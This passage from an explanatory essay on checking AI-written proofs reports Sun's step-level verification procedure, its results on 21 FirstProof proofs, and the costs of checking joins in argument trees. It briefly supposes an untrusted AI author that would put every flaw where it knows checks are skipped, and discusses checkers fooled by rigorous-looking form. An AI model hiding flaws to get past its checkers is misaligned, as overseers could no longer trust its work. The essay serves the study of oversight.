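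The premise and rebuilding tests can't distinguish the two situations because they use only what the model wrote. They show that the argument is incomplete, but whether the answer is true depends on the training plan. It therefore makes sense to ask the model for the missing premise before rejecting its argument, although each resubmission gives a false answer another chance to pass.

### Strict checks of research proofs

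Sun (2026), in *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification*, combines several of these tests in one procedure. The author's text fixes what has to be checked, and an AI agent, running on GPT-5.4, decides how to divide it:

1. The agent splits the proof into small steps. Every sentence with mathematical content must appear word for word in at least one step.
2. For each step, it writes out the argument in more detail and lists three kinds of support: statements from the proof that still hold at that point, theorems from outside, and routine background facts. An assumption made for one case no longer counts once that case is over.
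3. Every outside theorem needs an exact statement, a proof or precise source, and a reason why it applies. The agent keeps a list of those still without support.
4. Each step is open, verified or flawed. The agent may call a step flawed only if it can point to a specific false statement or invalid inference, and it must then re-examine that objection.
5. If a step is too coarse, the agent splits it again. It may not verify a step by substituting a different argument.
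6. The proof passes only if every step is verified. It fails if the agent confirms a flaw, or if five rounds in a row bring no progress.

The ban on substitute arguments matters because a capable checker can accidentally repair a bad step, as the Lean translator did with students' mistakes.

Sun tested the procedure on 21 proofs that AI systems had written for FirstProof, a set of research-level problems. Experts had judged 11 valid and 10 invalid. The figures are averages over three runs. For an invalid proof, the checker also had to identify a faulty step.

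| Method | Valid proofs accepted (of 11) | Invalid proofs rejected (of 10) |
|---|---|---|
| One reading of the whole proof | 8.3 | 7.7 |
| One strict reading, sentence by sentence | 7.3 | 8 |
| Separate small steps, free-form comments | 9 | 9 |
| Sun's procedure | 8 | 10 |

Splitting the proof into separate steps accounts for most of the improvement. Compared with splitting alone, the rules about support caught one more invalid proof but wrongly rejected one more valid one, so both methods got 18 of 21 right. With so few proofs, the difference in errors may be due to chance.

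The extra catch was a flawed proof that used a general rule about covering spaces, which doesn't hold for the infinite spaces in question. The other methods accepted it in every run. Sun then shortened the proof, added an assumption that experts take for granted, and ran the procedure ten times. Nine runs refused to verify the faulty step, and one accepted it without careful checking. The objections were partly wrong, because the agent complained that the step contradicted earlier statements, which is expected in a proof by contradiction.

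The three rejected valid proofs relied on unstated conventions. In two of them, the agent noticed that a positive semi-definite matrix can have zeros on its diagonal, so the proof couldn't invert those entries. Experts assume that these matrices have no such zeros. The third proof assumed that a certain group was linear, and the procedure verified the proof after Sun supplied that assumption and a reference solution. Agreeing on such conventions beforehand, as in the definitions test, would probably have led the procedure to accept some of these proofs.

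In the successful run on that third proof, one step combined two separate links between mathematical objects, so the agent checked each link as its own step and the join as a third. It first called the joining step flawed because of a theorem it had found, then realised that the theorem concerned a different object and withdrew the objection. It could verify the join only after verifying both links.

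Sun also reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro classified all 21 proofs correctly in a single reading when the prompt told it to look for flaws or gaps. Sun suspects the model had been exposed to public discussions of these problems. If so, these proofs can't show which method is best, and the comparison would need new ones.

### Counting the joins

A tree needs checks on its joins as well as its pieces, and the number of joins depends on how many pieces meet at each one. The table shows this for a tree with 64 pieces at the bottom.

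| Claims under each join | Levels of joins | Joins | Pieces and joins together | Share skipped by checking only pieces | Pairs to compare within joins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 6 | 63 | 127 | 50% | 63 |
| Four | 3 | 21 | 85 | 25% | 126 |
| Eight | 2 | 9 | 73 | 12% | 252 |

In the two-way tree, checking only the pieces skips the joins, which are 63 of the 127 checks. If honest mistakes were spread evenly across the tree, this would miss almost half of them, but an untrusted author who knew the joins went unchecked would put every flaw there.

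Using wider joins means there are fewer of them, but each is harder to judge because the checker has to compare every pair of claims under it to find any that overlap or conflict. A two-way join has one pair, a four-way join has six and an eight-way join has 28, so the total number of pairs grows even as the number of joins falls.

Suppose the checker passes each true two-way join independently with probability 0.99. It then passes all 63 joins of a true answer about 53 per cent of the time. With the eight-way tree, it accepts as many true answers if it passes each of the nine joins with probability 0.93. But the flaw in a false answer may be in a single join, and the checker is more likely to miss it among eight claims than between two.

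Narrow joins also make the tree deeper. Wang and colleagues tested Fang and colleagues' method on arithmetic problems in which each result feeds into later ones. Its score fell from 99 per cent on the smallest problems to 47 per cent on the largest. Wang and colleagues' own method, which also tests whether each block supports the next, fell from 98 to 57 per cent. The larger problems also had more steps, so depth may not be the only cause.

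### Checkers who can't follow the argument

The strongest objection to the mixed arrangement is that judging whether the pieces combine can take as much knowledge as judging the whole answer. Anyone can see why guards might need the exhibits in place, but few people could say whether the two links in Sun's proof combine as the author claims, even with every premise written out. The checker can ask for a smaller step, but must then judge how the new pieces combine too. In an obfuscated argument, neither side may be able to say which piece is false.

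A checker that doesn't understand the argument can still use a program to find circular reasoning, missing steps and uncovered sentences. It can also refuse to pass anything it can't verify. Sun's procedure does this with open steps, so a checker that doesn't understand a step will usually reject a true proof rather than pass a flawed one. However, this works only if the checker notices that it doesn't understand, and in one of the ten runs on the shortened proof it didn't.

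The extra structure may even mislead, because a proof with numbered steps, named premises and a stated glue claim looks more careful than a paragraph of prose, whether or not its inferences are valid. Sun thinks the methods that accepted the false rule about covering spaces did so because of its rigorous form. Requiring an exact source for each outside theorem partly helps, since somebody can check whether the source contains the theorem and under what conditions.

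Every added test also rejects some true answers. If each of the five tests wrongly rejects 5 per cent of true answers, about 77 per cent pass all five when the errors are independent, and 95 per cent pass when every test rejects the same answers. Stable arguments are wrongly rejected less often, because they can still pass when one join is wrongly rejected.
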